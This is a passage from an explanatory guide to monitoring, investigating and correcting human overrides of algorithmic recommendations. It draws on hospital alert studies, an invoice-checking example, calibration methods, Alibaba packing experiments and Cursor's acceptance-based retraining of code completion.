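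The hospital had made only minor revisions to the software. Staff turnover can't explain the rise either, because the study included only doctors who had prescribed in every month. Cha and colleagues suggest that a year of use had made doctors familiar with the system and tired of it. But the vendor updated the alert database every month, and the researchers report that alerts also became more frequent after the first year, so some of the new alerts may have been less useful. The researchers didn't assess whether any override was appropriate. With a CUSUM, the hospital would have known to investigate the rise, but not which explanation was right.

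### False alarms when many groups are watched

The total override rate can hide a problem that affects only one type of invoice, so the firm will want to watch each type separately. Suppose it splits its 400 weekly recommendations into eight types with 50 each. Each type has an upper limit of 25.8%, which 13 overrides would exceed. In samples this small, 13 or more overrides occur by chance in about one week in 200, nearly four times as often as the usual three-standard-error rule implies. With eight types, the firm can expect about two false alarms a year, compared with one every ten years for the total. If it also watches every clerk, supplier and model version, someone will be investigating a false alarm most of the time.

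Raising the limit for each type to 16 overrides, or 32%, would almost eliminate false alarms. But if the true rate for one type doubled to 24%, the chance of detecting it in a given week would drop from roughly 40% to roughly 12%. Combining four weeks is usually better, since 200 recommendations lower the upper limit to 18.9%. The firm can also respond to a first alarm in a small group by checking whether the next few weeks confirm it. This check should exclude the week that raised the alarm, because a group that stands out among many will nearly always look unusual in that week.

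### Changes in the mix of cases

An override rate can also rise or fall because the mix of cases has changed. Suppose clerks override 5% of recommendations on routine invoices and 40% on complex ones, such as those with customs charges. If 10% of invoices are complex, the overall rate is 8.5%. If the firm starts importing more and complex invoices increase to 30% of the total, the overall rate rises to 15.5%, although neither the model nor the clerks have changed. With 400 recommendations a week and a usual rate of 8.5%, the upper limit would be 12.7%, so the new rate would set off an alarm.

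A shift towards easy cases is worse, because it can hide a real problem. In the bottom row of this table, clerks override 8% of routine recommendations instead of 5%, but the overall override rate hardly changes because there are fewer complex invoices.

| | Complex invoices | Routine overridden | Complex overridden | Total | Total at the old mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 10% | 5% | 40% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
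| More complex invoices | 30% | 5% | 40% | 15.5% | 8.5% |
| Worse on routine invoices | 2% | 8% | 40% | 8.6% | 11.2% |

The right-hand column is a *standardised* rate, $\sum_g w_g r_g$, where $w_g$ is the old share of cases of type $g$ and $r_g$ is that type's current override rate. The firm has to define the types by facts known before the clerk decides, such as whether the invoice includes a customs charge. If it classed an invoice as complex because a clerk had spent a long time on it, a faulty model could make routine invoices count as complex.

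Even if a change in the mix of invoices explains a rise in overrides, the model may have learned mostly from domestic invoices and be badly calibrated on imports. The FDIC's credit-card manual warns that a score built for one population will probably perform differently on another. If the standardised rate stays the same while the share of complex invoices triples, the firm doesn't need to investigate why clerks are overriding more, but it should still audit some complex invoices.

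#### Differences by rank and severity in an emergency department

Real differences between groups may not be the ones a manager would expect. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, studied the emergency department of the same Seoul hospital over the same 18 months. Doctors there received 102,887 alerts and overrode 63.8% of them. Because doctors could ignore an alert without clicking anything, a program counted an override when the doctor completed the order without making the relevant change. The program's classifications matched two clinicians' reading of a sample 95% of the time.

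| Group | Alerts | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Residents (in specialist training) | 93,022 | 64.2% |
| Fellows (in further training) | 8,174 | 61.1% |
| Faculty (senior doctors) | 1,691 | 55.9% |
| Patients at severity level 1 (most severe) | 1,597 | 57.1% |
| Level 2 | 8,985 | 60.3% |
| Level 3 | 45,759 | 62.4% |
| Level 4 | 41,171 | 65.7% |
| Level 5 (least severe) | 5,375 | 68.6% |

Senior doctors overrode alerts less often than residents, though they might be expected to override more because they already know what an alert tells them. The gap remained after Yoo and colleagues adjusted for severity, main complaint, specialty, type of alert and type of drug, with the odds of an override an estimated 27% lower for faculty than for residents. The figures don't show which group was right more often. Skilled and unskilled bail judges overrode at similar rates, so a difference in override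 rates is weak evidence of a difference in skill.

Doctors also overrode a smaller share of alerts for the sickest patients, whereas in the invoice example the hard cases have the higher override rate. A hospital that assumed sicker patients meant more overrides would correct its figures in the wrong direction. The effect of severity was also modest. The department received about 1,300 alerts a week, which puts its control limits about four points either side of 63.8%, and the rate would have risen by only 4.8 points even if every patient had been at the lowest severity. Override rates varied more by the patient's main complaint, from 49% for nausea and vomiting to 86% for cuts, so main complaint would be the more useful variable to standardise by.

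### Reviewing hundreds of alerts

Large hospitals have too many alerts to investigate every one with a high override rate. The Mayo Clinic had about 1,500 interruptive alerts in the first half of 2023, and Al Wahsh and colleagues found that eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides. Doctors and nurses overrode those eleven about 95% of the time, but they also overrode the rest 75% of the time, so a fixed threshold such as 70% would have been little help in choosing which alerts to investigate first.

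Eight of the eleven alerts had stable trends. The team showed these to an existing panel of more than thirty doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff, and asked why each alert was needed and why people overrode it. The panel attributed four of the eight, with override rates from 86% to 96%, mainly to regulation. One, for example, interrupts nurses about discharge planning because the hospital has to show that it complies with a rule. A high override rate is a poor reason to remove such an alert, though it might be a reason to change the rule. Other alerts had design problems. One about checking a patient's existing medicines appeared whenever a physician opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished with it. Staff overrode it 99% of the time, and it accounted for 13% of all overrides.

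The other three alerts, including the isolation alert, were rising sharply in frequency. Their override rate averaged 95.3%, almost the same as the 95.0% for the stable ones. The team looked for points where an alert's frequency had at least doubled or halved. A chart of the override rate alone could easily have missed these changes, so a firm should also set limits for the number of recommendations. If the invoice model recommended twice as many holds and clerks kept overriding the same share, the override rate would stay flat while the number of mistaken holds doubled.

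The isolation alert's logic was not faulty, and the end of universal masking only partly explained the spike in overrides. Interviews at the site with the most overrides showed that the alert began as a surveillance tool for infection-control staff and later started interrupting nurses, who felt that responding to it wasn't their job. Many of the nurses were also new. The team recommended showing the alert only to infection-control staff, without interrupting them. If the alert had been a model that retrained whenever overrides spiked, it would have been trained on overrides from nurses who objected to being asked.

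*Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes how Vanderbilt University Medical Center reviewed its alerts in 2020. The hospital had 419 alerts that appeared 488,425 times a week, and staff accepted only 9.1% of the interruptive ones. It ranked groups of related alerts by a burden score, which adds the number of times they appeared to ten times the number of overrides of interruptive alerts. The influenza-vaccination alerts, with 39,740 appearances and 6,681 such overrides a week, scored 106,550. Staff then volunteered to review alerts of their choice in a competition called Clickbusters.

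Each review had ten steps. In the first seven, reviewers read the alert's logic, figures and history, looked at a sample of cases and comments, checked the medical evidence, listed possible improvements and discussed them with the people affected. They then changed the alert, tested it, released it and watched the results.

| Result of the review | Alerts |
|---|---|
| No change needed | 32 |
| Modified | 42 |
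| Turned off | 10 |
| Total | 84 |

Staff at one hospital overrode or ignored nearly all alerts, but more than a third of the alerts reviewed needed no change. Reviewers chose which alerts to review, so the proportion might be different for the other 335.

The programme removed about 71,000 alert appearances a week, or 14.6% of the original 488,425. McCoy and colleagues report a 15.4% cut because they added the percentages from two rounds with different starting points. A single unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness accounted for 40,813 of the appearances removed, or 57%. The first round ran from March to May 2020, when the pandemic was changing how many patients came in, so the team used the alerts that nobody had modified as a comparison. If those had dropped by 20%, for instance, the team would have credited the programme with only 80% of the drop in the modified alerts. The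 study didn't measure whether patients did better or worse.

### What a crossed threshold should start

A crossed threshold should start an investigation that begins with the cheapest checks and stops once it has found an adequate explanation. For the invoice firm, the stages could be:

1. Check the count. Someone confirms that the log is complete, that unopened invoices aren't in the denominator, and that the screen and the menu of reasons haven't changed. This takes an hour or two.
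2. Find where the change is. An analyst calculates the standardised rate and compares types of invoice, clerks, model versions and recommendations to pay or hold.
3. Find out why. She reads the reason codes and comments for the affected group and interviews a few of the clerks.
4. Check who was right. The firm audits a random sample of that group, including recommendations that clerks accepted.
5. Decide what to change, if anything. The options include the data, the cut-off, the instructions to clerks and the model.

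Suppose clerks override 72 of 400 recommendations one week, or 18%. The log is in order, so the analyst moves to the second stage and finds that clerks overrode 28 of the 50 freight recommendations, where six would be normal, and 44 of the other 350, which is close to the usual 12%. For 20 of the 28, clerks chose "the system's data is wrong" as the reason, and several mentioned a carrier's new rates. The saved inputs confirm that the system was still comparing invoices with last year's price list. Someone loads the new list and leaves the model unchanged. The firm should still audit the 22 freight recommendations that clerks accepted, since some of those were probably wrong for the same reason.

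Automatic retraining on the 28 freight overrides would have led the model to treat freight invoices above the listed price as usually fine. It would have kept doing so after somebody corrected the list, and the firm would then have paid real overcharges.

The firm should write down in advance who receives the alarm, how long each stage may take and who can suspend the recommendations in the meantime. If the first checks reveal a definite fault that could do serious harm, such as a wrong drug dose, it makes sense to switch off the affected recommendations before the audit is finished. An unexplained rise in overrides is a weaker reason to switch them off, because operators would also lose the correct recommendations.

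When an investigation does lead to a new model, the 2011 guidance recommended testing the old and new versions against the same real outcomes. If the new one isn't better, it shouldn't replace the old one yet.

US makers of medical devices can settle much of this with the regulator beforehand. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the maker describes the particular changes it expects to make to an AI device, how it will develop and test each one, and what the risks are. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application each time. A plan can specify what prompts retraining, such as a drop in accuracy at some hospitals, but the retrained model must still pass the plan's tests before release. The invoice firm has no regulator to satisfy, but it could likewise set the test for a new model before an alarm goes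 off, when nobody is yet under pressure to stop the overrides.

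## Choosing and fitting a correction

An investigation into a pattern of overrides should identify the cause, because different causes need different corrections. Retraining the model on the overrides themselves is seldom the right correction.

| Diagnosis | Repair | Likely result of retraining on the overrides instead |
|---|---|---|
| The model's probabilities are wrong | Recalibrate them against audited outcomes | The model copies the clerks' mistakes along with their corrections |
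| Clerks weigh the costs differently from the firm | Change the cut-off, or explain the firm's costs to the clerks | Correct probabilities become wrong |
| Clerks have private information | Add it to the model's inputs, or leave those cases to the clerks | The score moves for every invoice that looks similar, whatever the clerks knew about it |
| A rule or data source is broken | Fix it at the source | The model learns to compensate for a fault that somebody later fixes |
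| Clerks lack skill or confidence | Provide training, or support on the screen | The system drops a correct recommendation because it is hard to carry out |

If clerks override because they lack time, the firm needs more staff or fewer recommendations. If they override at random, clearer instructions may help, but the model doesn't need to change.

When several diagnoses apply, the firm should fix broken data first, because scores based on last year's price list, for example, will change once someone loads the new one. It should then add any new inputs, which will change the scores again, and recalibrate after that. It should set the cut-off last, because the formula that derives it from the costs of mistakes assumes calibrated probabilities.

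### An audit with two diagnoses

Suppose the invoice model recommends holding 1,000 invoices, with a mean score of 0.65, and clerks reject 400 of these recommendations. The firm audits a random 200 of the accepted holds and 200 of the rejected ones. It finds errors in 62% of the accepted holds and 35% of the rejected ones, so the rate for all 1,000 is

$$0.6 \times 62\% + 0.4 \times 35\% \approx 51\%.$$

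With samples of this size the true rate is probably between 46% and 56%, so the model overpredicts. The clerks were also right to treat the invoices differently, since the fault rate was 27 percentage points lower, give or take about nine, among those they rejected.

That difference doesn't yet prove that the clerks know something the model doesn't. If they could see the scores and just rejected the 400 lowest, they might produce a large gap without any knowledge of their own. The firm therefore has to compare invoices with similar scores. Suppose there are only three scores, and the audit, scaled up to all 1,000 invoices, gives these results:

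| Score | Invoices | Faulty | Held by clerks | Faulty among those held | Faulty among those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 500 | 40% | 60% | 53% | 20% |
| 0.70 | 300 | 56% | 60% | 67% | 40% |
| 0.825 | 200 | 72% | 60% | 77% | 65% |
| Mean 0.65 | 1,000 | 51% | 60% | 62% | 35% |

Rejecting the 400 lowest scores would have produced a 19-point gap. The actual gap is larger, and it appears at every score, so the clerks are using something the score doesn't capture. They may have private information, or they may be making better use of the same inputs. The earlier test that pairs invoices with matching inputs can help distinguish these explanations.

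The audit therefore supports two repairs. Recalibration can correct the 14-point error in the average, but it can't separate two invoices with the same score. The model needs a new input to do that. If the reason codes and comments show that clerks often phone the carrier, the firm could add a field for whether the carrier has confirmed the charge, train a version of the model that uses it, and check whether that version predicts audited errors better. If logging the calls would take more time than it saves, the firm can leave the field out and let clerks keep using what they learn from the calls.

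Whether the clerks' rejections helped depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. The clerks paid 140 faulty invoices and held 228 sound ones, for a total of 368 mistakes. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have made 488 mistakes, all needless holds. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the clerks did better. If paying a faulty invoice costs four times as much as a needless hold, their mistakes cost as much as 788 needless holds, and they should have accepted every recommendation. The firm has to work out these costs before it can treat the 400 rejections as corrections.

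### Platt scaling

Recalibration leaves the model as it is and passes its scores through a correction. Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, uses a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) applies it to the log-odds of the original probability $\hat p$:

$$z = \ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}, \qquad \hat p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(Az+B)}}.$$

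$B$ moves all the probabilities up or down, and $A$ spreads them out or pulls them together. With $A = 1$ and $B = 0$, the probabilities stay the same. A program finds the values of $A$ and $B$ that make the outcomes in a set of checked cases as likely as possible. Developers then apply the curve with those values to new cases.

For the audited invoices, the program would return $A = 1$ and $B \approx -0.61$, which multiplies the odds of an error by 6/11. A score of 0.55 means odds of 11 to 9, so the corrected odds are 6 to 9, or a probability of 0.40. Similarly, 0.70 becomes 0.56 and 0.825 becomes 0.72, which are exactly the audited rates. Real data would not fit this neatly. The 500 invoices scored 0.55 drop below the cut-off of 0.5, so the system now recommends paying them.

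The firm audited half of the rejected holds but only a third of the accepted ones, so the program has to count each audited rejection twice and each audited acceptance three times. Without these weights, it would fit the curve to an average of 48.5% instead of 51%. The audit covered only recommended holds, so it provides no evidence about scores below 0.5. The firm should audit some recommended payments before applying the curve to them.

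Temperature scaling is a simpler method that adjusts only $A$. It can pull overconfident probabilities towards 0.5 but can't move them past it, so it couldn't turn 0.55 into 0.40.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression, whose use for calibration Nizri and colleagues trace to 2002, assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. Under that rule, it picks the probabilities with the smallest total squared distance from the outcomes. The usual algorithm starts at the lowest score and merges neighbouring groups when the higher-scoring one has the lower observed rate. Suppose equal numbers of invoices scored 0.56 and 0.60 are faulty 50% and 40% of the time. The algorithm merges them and gives both groups 45%. If 45% were lower than the rate for the next group down, it would merge that group too. The resulting function is a staircase that gives every invoice on a step the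 same probability.

Isotonic regression can correct distortions that Platt scaling's curve can't follow, but it needs more data. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) likewise finds that Platt scaling needs fewer cases if its curve has the right shape and is biased if it doesn't, while isotonic regression tends to overfit small samples. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) adds that Platt scaling keeps cases in their original order, whereas isotonic regression can create ties. A firm that uses scores to decide which invoices to check first would lose some of that order to ties.

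The ends of the staircase can be especially problematic. If the twelve highest-scored invoices in the audit are all faulty, isotonic regression gives every invoice in that range a probability of exactly 1. Yet even if one in ten such invoices is sound, there is a 28% chance that all twelve will be faulty. *Beyond ECE* (2026) tested both methods on 15 datasets with a measure designed to detect risky overconfidence. The uncorrected model was risky on six datasets, compared with eleven after isotonic regression and three after Platt scaling.

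Platt scaling and isotonic regression do not always help. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compares five corrections on 21 types of model using log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Platt scaling reduced log-loss by almost 10% on average but improved it in only 49.8% of cases. Isotonic regression slightly increased it on average. Beta calibration, a more flexible relative of Platt scaling, helped most often, in 67.1% of cases. Some of the strongest models seldom benefited from any correction.

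These results are probably too pessimistic for the invoice firm. Manokhin and Grønhaug had to hold back some training data to fit each correction, so the corrected models learned from fewer cases. The firm would correct an existing model with newly audited invoices, and an error of 14 points leaves plenty of room for improvement. With 400 audited invoices, Platt scaling or beta calibration is a better first choice than isotonic regression.

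### Why the target should be outcomes

Both methods need a yes-or-no label for each case, and the program will run whether that label means "the clerk held it" or "it was faulty". In the example, clerks held 60% of the invoices at each of the three scores, so Platt scaling fitted to their decisions would set $A$ to zero and give all 1,000 invoices a probability of 0.60. The probabilities would no longer distinguish a group with a 40% error rate from one with 72%, and their average would still be nine points too high.

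A firm that checks only the invoices it holds would get a different wrong answer because of selective labels. Among those invoices, the error rates at the three scores are 53%, 67% and 77%. These are close enough to 0.55, 0.70 and 0.825 that the firm might well decide not to correct the model.

Overrides are still useful for choosing which invoices to audit. The firm can sample more heavily from the invoice types with the most rejections, as long as it weights the results to undo the oversampling when it fits the correction.

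### Giving skilled operators more weight

For some decisions nobody will know the right answer for months, if ever. Developers may then have little to learn from except the operators' choices, and they have to decide whose choices to trust. Singh and colleagues propose a model in which skilled clinicians choose the better action more reliably. Write $R(r)$ for the value of the recommended action, $R(a')$ for the value of the clinician's alternative and $\kappa$ for her skill on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability that she prefers the alternative is

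$$\sigma\big(\beta(\kappa)\,[R(a') - R(r)]\big), \qquad \beta(\kappa) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\kappa,$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as in Platt scaling. If her alternative is better by one unit, a clinician with $\beta = 2$ chooses it 88% of the time and one with $\beta = 0.5$ only 62% of the time. The values also depend on the patient and on the clinic's payment contract. Developers don't know them, so a program searches for the values that best explain the recorded choices and gives more weight to those of skilled clinicians.

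The aim is to prevent suppression bias, the loss of correct recommendations that most clinicians find difficult. In the earlier example, 35 of 50 clinicians override a heart drug. Singh and colleagues put the skill of such clinicians at about 0.2. Suppose the 15 who accept have a skill of 0.9, and treat the method as a simple vote in which each clinician's weight is $\beta(\kappa)$. The recommendation survives if

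$$15\,(\beta_0 + 0.9\beta_1) > 35\,(\beta_0 + 0.2\beta_1), \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \beta_1 > 3.1\,\beta_0.$$

| Skill weight $\beta_1$, with $\beta_0 = 1$ | Votes for the drug | Votes against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 35 |
| 1 | 28.5 | 42 |
| 3.1 | 57 | 57 |
| 10 | 150 | 105 |

So giving skill some weight may not be enough, and Singh and colleagues don't give values for $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$. The simple vote may be too strict a test, though. In their equations, $\beta$ appears both in the probability of each choice and as a weight on each record. If both apply, each clinician counts in proportion to $\beta^2$, and the recommendation stands if $\beta_1$ is above about $0.9\,\beta_0$.

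The result is also sensitive to the skill estimates. If the 35 overriders had a skill of 0.4 instead of 0.2, no value of $\beta_1$ would change the outcome of the simple vote.

#### Where the skill estimates come from

The program alternates between estimating skill and value. It first rates each clinician by how well the current values predict her behaviour, then uses those skill ratings to re-estimate the values, and repeats. Because each estimate depends on the other, a bad start could be hard to correct. If the first round counts everyone equally, the 35 overrides outweigh the 15 acceptances, and the program estimates that the drug is the worse choice. That estimate predicts the overriders' behaviour well and the accepters' badly, so the next round rates the overriders as the skilled group. Singh and colleagues propose starting with skill estimates based on credentials and experience,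 but they also propose weighting overrides equally for the first four to eight weeks.

To check the finished model against patients' outcomes, developers would set aside some cases with known outcomes and see how patients fared under the actions the model ranks higher. If those actions go with worse outcomes, the developers would reject the model and start again with stronger assumptions about which clinicians are skilled. Because they keep outcomes out of the training, the check doesn't depend on the clinicians' opinions.

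Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the outside check needs careful statistics. Doctors may refer their sickest patients to a specialist, so referral can be associated with bad outcomes even when it was the right choice. Some outcomes will be missing because patients change insurers or get care elsewhere. The check is also weakest where outcomes are slow or unclear, which is where skill weighting is most useful.

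Skilled clinicians can also share a bad habit, and giving their overrides extra weight would spread it faster. Singh and colleagues call this *amplification bias* and suggest comparing the model with guidelines and other sites. As a minimum version of their method, they suggest weighting overrides by experience or credentials and monitoring whether recommendations drift towards simpler actions. Monitoring for drift is easy and sensible, but the weighting is more doubtful because, among the bail judges, neither years of experience nor a law degree was significantly linked to skill.

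The invoice firm can audit invoices and fit the model to the results, so it doesn't need a vote. It could also use the audits to see which clerks need help. For a clinician who is unsure how to start the drug, Singh and colleagues would keep the recommendation and add the patient's kidney and potassium results, a statement that they are within safe limits, a starting dose and a date for the next blood test. For a clerk who has never queried a customs charge, the firm might add a draft letter and the name of someone to call.

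### Building predicted overrides into recommendations

When warehouse workers have difficulty following a recommendation, that can be a good reason to change it. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines packing at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, where software selects a box for each order and gives the packer instructions for arranging the items. The original software was designed to minimize wasted space. Workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing.

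Sun and colleagues distinguish two types of deviation. In *information deviations*, the worker knows more than the algorithm and has a better solution. In *complexity deviations*, the worker can't or doesn't want to follow the instructions exactly, for example because the items have awkward shapes. Sun and colleagues built a new version of the algorithm that predicts which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box and changes the instructions for those packages in advance.

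They then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new software. The experiment lasted two weeks in 2018 and covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to a summary of the same paper listed under Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022). Among the packages the new version targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, reports that the change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year, even though larger boxes may cost more.

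The saving in time is the important result, because any system can reduce overrides by recommending what people were going to do anyway. The invoice software could predict which holds clerks will reject and recommend payment instead. The override rate would drop, but the firm would keep paying the same faulty invoices. At Alibaba, a box that is hard to pack takes extra time, which the old software ignored and the experiment measured.

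The prediction was also far from perfect. Under the old software, workers didn't choose a larger box for about 70% of the targeted packages, so the new version probably gave larger boxes to many packages that didn't need them. Wasting some cardboard is a minor problem, but a similar error with a heart drug would be serious. If people struggle to follow a recommendation that is still worth following, it is better to support them than to make the recommendation easier.

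### Recommendations that target people's mistakes

A system can also concentrate on the cases that people get wrong without help. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, call this *learning from mistakes*. For each type of case, developers look at decisions that people made without a recommendation and find out how often these were wrong. If the two kinds of mistake cost the same, the basic rule for invoices would be:

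- Recommend a hold if more than half of the invoices that clerks paid unaided were faulty.
- Recommend payment if more than half of those they held unaided were sound.
- Otherwise make no recommendation.

As an illustration, suppose the clerks in the audit example would have made the same decisions unaided. The rule would recommend a hold only for invoices scored 0.825, because 65% of those that clerks paid were faulty. It would make no recommendation at the other two scores. If clerks followed it completely, their mistakes would drop from 368 to 344. (The 65% comes from only 40 audited invoices, so the true figure could be as low as about half.)

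The rule can be bolder if people tend to follow recommendations when they would otherwise have been wrong. Of every 100 invoices scored 0.70 that clerks paid, 40 were faulty and 60 sound. If clerks follow a recommendation to hold equally often in both groups, it causes more mistakes than it prevents. If they are twice as likely to follow it for a faulty invoice, then for every 20 mistakes it prevents it causes only 15, and the recommendation helps. Write $\lambda$ for this ratio, and $C_M$ and $C_F$ for the costs of a miss and a false alarm. The system should recommend a hold when the share of faulty invoices among those that clerks paid unaided is at least

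$$\frac{C_F}{\lambda C_M + C_F}.$$

A matching formula applies to recommendations to pay, and if both conditions are met, the system makes the recommendation with the larger benefit. With $\lambda = 2$ and equal costs, the rule would recommend payment at 0.55 and a hold at 0.70 and 0.825, the same as the recalibrated model. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that their rule gives the best guaranteed result for a chosen $\lambda$, provided, among other things, that having the system doesn't make people's own decisions worse. The rule also requires the true answer for both paid and held invoices, so the firm would have to audit a random sample of the decisions that clerks made without a recommendation.

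#### A test with hiring decisions

McLaughlin and Spiess tested the general idea in an online game with 1,083 participants, who each reviewed 25 invented applicants and decided one by one whether to hire them. Participants knew which role each applicant wanted, and the algorithm knew only the applicant's personality type. Either fact alone was enough to make the right decision 76% of the time. All applicants for engineering jobs were good, so participants needed no help with those applicants.

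A *predictive* algorithm recommended whatever was most often right for each personality type. A *complementary* algorithm ignored the engineers and recommended whatever was most often right for the rest. Two other versions sometimes made no recommendation.

| Recommendations | Correct decisions | Recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |
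| Predictive, with some left out | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary, with some left out | 80.1% | 28.2% |

Participants made the most correct decisions with the complementary algorithm, although they overrode it more often than the predictive one. Its advice was wrong for some engineers, and participants often knew to ignore that advice. A developer who chose the algorithm with the lower override rate would have picked the worse of the two.

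This setting was favourable because the researchers knew exactly what the participants knew and showed them how role and personality determined who was good. When McLaughlin and Spiess instead applied the learning-from-mistakes rule to the unaided decisions alone, it produced the complementary algorithm for high values of $\lambda$ and the predictive one for intermediate values. No one could determine the right value from those decisions, so a firm has to learn it from how its own clerks respond to recommendations.

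### Testing the correction before and during release

The firm should first test a correction on audited invoices that weren't used to fit it, preferably from a later month. One suitable measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for faulty, 0 for sound), so lower is better. In the audit example, the original scores would get 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 from giving every invoice a probability of 0.5. The recalibrated scores would get 0.234. The firm should also check each trade separately, because a correction that is right on average could improve the scores for catering invoices but worsen those for freight.

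The override rate would be a misleading test here. Recalibration reduces wrong recommendations from 488 to 388. But if clerks kept making the same decisions, they would override 300 of the 500 recommendations at the lowest score instead of 200, and the overall override rate would rise from 40% to 50%.

Tests on past invoices can't show how clerks will respond to new recommendations, so the firm should release the new version in stages:

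1. It runs the new version in the background for a few weeks, without showing its recommendations, to find software faults and unexpected changes.
2. It shows the new version to a small, randomly chosen group and keeps the old one for everyone else.
3. It audits a random sample of final decisions from both groups and compares what their mistakes cost.
4. It extends the new version to more clerks if the results are good, and otherwise goes back to the old one.

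Versions can be randomized by invoice, as with the orders at Alibaba, or by person, as in the hiring game. Randomizing by invoice needs fewer clerks. But McLaughlin and Spiess point out that people's response to one recommendation can depend on what else the system recommends. A clerk who sees both versions may judge each in light of the other, so randomizing by clerk gives a better idea of what will happen after a full release.

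A small trial can detect only large effects. If 37% of final decisions are wrong under the old version and 27% under the new one, the firm needs about 340 audited invoices from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the new version only reduces the figure to 34%, the firm needs about 4,000 from each. Both numbers are higher if the firm assigns versions by clerk, because decisions by the same clerk tend to be similar. For a small improvement, the firm may have to rely mostly on the test with past invoices and use the staged release to check that nothing has become much worse.

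## What happens when a system learns from acceptance

Once a corrected system is in use, it produces the data for the next correction. When developers change the system to reduce overrides, operators see different recommendations, and the new log contains only their responses to those. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a model feedback loop and warns that its effects may not show until the model has been in use for some time.

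Suppose the invoice system recommends 100 holds a month for each of three kinds of invoice. Clerks reject 10 of the holds on goods, 30 on freight and 60 on customs charges, which they find hard to query. An audit would find 70 faulty invoices for goods, 60 for freight and 65 for customs charges, but the firm doesn't run one. Each month the firm drops the kind of hold that clerks reject most.

| Month | Holds recommended for | Override rate on holds | Faulty invoices the system flags |
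|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goods, freight, customs | 33% | 195 |
| 2 | Goods, freight | 20% | 130 |
| 3 | Goods | 10% | 70 |

By month 3 the override rate has dropped by more than two-thirds, but the system flags just over a third as many faulty invoices. This is suppression bias, which can't be seen in the month 3 log because the log contains no customs or freight holds.

### Cursor's code completion

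Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs a loop of this kind several times a day. Its completion model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit whenever she types or moves the cursor, and she can accept the suggestion with one key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

The simplest way to raise the acceptance rate is to filter suggestions. According to Jain, GitHub Copilot did this in 2022 with a small model that used 11 inputs, such as the programming language and the programmer's response to the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor instead retrained Tab itself by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher average reward. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and showing nothing 0. If the chance of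 acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. This is the cut-off formula for invoices again, with a needless interruption as the false alarm. Developers choose the 25% when they set the rewards, so it is a judgement about what an interruption costs. Cursor's real reward also takes account of a suggestion's length and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

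During training, the model varies its suggestions somewhat at random, and the training program makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. The method needs responses to the current version of the model, so after every update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh data, which takes one and a half to two hours.

Jain reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 250, the new one would make 790 and they would accept about 253. Rejections would fall from 750 to 537. Programmers would therefore get about as much help as before with fewer interruptions, which is an improvement even if the suggested code is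 no better.

#### What the acceptance rate leaves out

Neither figure shows whether the accepted code works, whether programmers keep it, whether they finish sooner, or how many of the withheld suggestions would have been useful. The acceptance rate can also rise without a better model. JetBrains' *AI Code Completion* (2025) describes a rise in acceptance and a fall in cancellations without any retraining of the model that writes the suggestions.

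Mozannar and colleagues used their Copilot logs to test a filter based on predicted acceptance. The filter could have avoided many suggestions that programmers rejected, but they also found that using acceptance as the reward can lower the quality of the suggestions shown. This could happen if the system favors a closing bracket, which almost everyone accepts, over a useful ten-line function that may have only a 40% chance of being accepted. Cursor's allowance for length should help with this.

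Developers can also measure how much of the accepted output users keep. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports 20% more "accepted and retained characters" and a 12% higher acceptance rate. The retained count leaves out code that a programmer accepts and soon deletes, but it still includes bugs that nobody has noticed.

Another option is to base the reward on time saved. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, do this for ordinary typing. Take the time to type one character as the unit. Reading a suggestion costs $\alpha$ per character, moving the eyes to it costs $\beta$, and accepting a suggestion of $L$ characters saves $L$. Showing it saves time on average if

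$$pL - \alpha L - \beta > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \alpha + \frac{\beta}{L}.$$

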